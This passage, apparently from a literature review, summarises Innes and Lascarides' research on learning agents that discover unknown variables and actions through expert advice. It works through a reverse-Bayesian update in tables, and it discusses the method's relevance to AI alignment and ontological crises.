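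Some concepts are harder to discover by chance than a new robot movement. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley. After several good harvests, many of its plants are deformed. A neighboring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of fungus and didn't know it could apply fungicide, and it probably wouldn't have discovered either by planting more barley.

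The agent now has to add fungus to its model of the farm, add fungicide to its actions, and work out how both affect its rewards. Innes and colleagues require the new model to be consistent and to allow for everything the agent has observed, however rare. Within those limits, the agent should keep the model simple and change it as little as possible. The principle of minimal change resembles the philosophical argument for reverse Bayesianism.

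In tests on randomly generated problems, the agent made one decision at a time and then received its reward. It learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of variables that mattered. A simpler agent that didn't have to account for everything it had observed did worse.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the approach to sequences of decisions. An expert watches the agent and occasionally says that a different action would have been better. This advice can introduce an action the agent had never thought of. When two pieces of advice seem to conflict, the agent can also discover that it is missing a concept.

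Suppose the expert tells a robot that it should have fetched its umbrella on one occasion and set off without it on another. If the robot has no concept of rain, and the two occasions were otherwise alike, it can't see how both pieces of advice could be right, so it asks the expert what was different and learns about rain. Similarly, if two situations look identical but give different rewards, the robot infers that its rewards depend on something it hasn't conceived of, and asks what that is.

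The agent designed by Innes and Lascarides addresses a weakness in Armstrong's proposal that an AI should ask for help when its reward splinters. Armstrong's agent has to think of the new feature before it can see that the reward is ambiguous, whereas theirs can notice a contradiction first and then ask for the missing feature. It can also revise the value of an old state. In the earlier example of the hospital's gas supply, if two apparently identical deliveries earned different rewards, this agent would ask why and could learn to value oxygen and nitrogen differently, but only if the rewards it received already reflected the difference.

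### Reverse Bayesianism in a learning agent

When the agent learns of a new variable, it has to revise its beliefs about which variables affect which others. Let S be a set of variables that might influence some outcome, Z the new variable, and P(S) the agent's probability, before it learned of Z, that S was the right set. The new probability is

P′(S) = (1 − ρ) × P(S) if S doesn't contain Z, and

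P′(S) = ρ × P(S without Z) if it does.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to getting wet depending only on rain, and 0.25 to it depending on nothing in the agent's model. The agent then learns about umbrellas and updates these probabilities with ρ set to 0.1, as in the experiments.

| What getting wet depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Nothing in the model | 0.25 | 0.225 |
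| Rain and umbrella | Not considered | 0.075 |
| Umbrella only | Not considered | 0.025 |

One old hypothesis is still three times as probable as the other, so the agent follows reverse Bayesianism. The programmer's choice of ρ determines how much probability goes to the new hypotheses. Innes and Lascarides keep ρ low because they want the agent to prefer simple models. Setting ρ this way is a practical answer to a question that philosophers have found very hard, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is the right number.

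They cite Karni and Vierø but use the term "reverse bayesianism" loosely, for any case in which the set of hypotheses expands, and don't use the axioms from which Karni and Vierø derived the rule. They also distinguish their work from models of unawareness in logic and game theory, which they say take the viewpoint of someone who knows everything. They wanted to model the agent's own viewpoint and help the agent overcome its unawareness.

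They prove that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy eventually falls below the level the expert will tolerate, however little the agent was aware of at the start. The proof assumes that every missing variable matters to the best policy and that the best policy always finishes the task. It also assumes that the expert is cooperative, knows the true problem completely and is never wrong.

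They tested the agent on two standard problems. In one, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. In the other, an agent has to shape, paint and connect parts in a factory to make products of the quality its customers want.

| | Coffee robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of state and action | 256 | 774,144 |
| Variables known at the start | 1 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
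| Actions known at the start | 1 of 4 | 4 of 14 |
| Steps in each run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs averaged | 50 | 20 |

In both problems, the agent learned the best policy. A second agent, which discarded its estimates of how the world works and what each state is worth whenever it discovered something new, took longer. In the coffee problem, a very tolerant expert never told the robot it could fetch an umbrella, because the robot was already performing well enough. This made the robot's final policy slightly worse but had little effect on its total reward.

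The experiments are good evidence that an agent shouldn't start learning from scratch whenever it makes a discovery. They are weaker evidence for reverse Bayesianism, because Innes and Lascarides didn't compare their agent with one that kept what it had learned but changed the old probability ratios. Innes and Lascarides also didn't test cases like Mahtani's, in which keeping the wrong ratios leads to absurd beliefs.

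The method assumes a perfect expert, which is the main obstacle to using it for alignment. People who oversee an advanced AI may also lack the concept that the AI is missing, and they may disagree about what the AI should value. Innes and Lascarides suggest that future work allow for a fallible expert. Even so, the method seems more useful than reverse Bayesianism alone for an agent facing an ontological crisis, because it revises the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. Macé and colleagues cite neither this work nor the work on MDPs with unawareness, although both lines of work deal with AI agents whose awareness grows.

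### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Schipper's bibliography includes some more recent work in computer science, but judging by the titles, most of it is about the logic of awareness rather than learning agents. A single arXiv query found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applies awareness growth or reverse Bayesianism to AI agents, language models or alignment, though a fuller search might find some.

One result of the query, *AwarenessBench* (2026), shows that the word "awareness" can mislead. It tests 15 cognitive functions in 18 language models and three groups of people. The models tended to do worse than people on self-awareness and on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. The tests measure cognitive abilities and don't address how a model should change its beliefs when it conceives of a new possibility.

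Researchers may also be working on unawareness without using the economists' terms. De Blanc's work on ontological crises and Armstrong's on model splintering are examples, and a search for "reverse Bayesianism" would have missed both.
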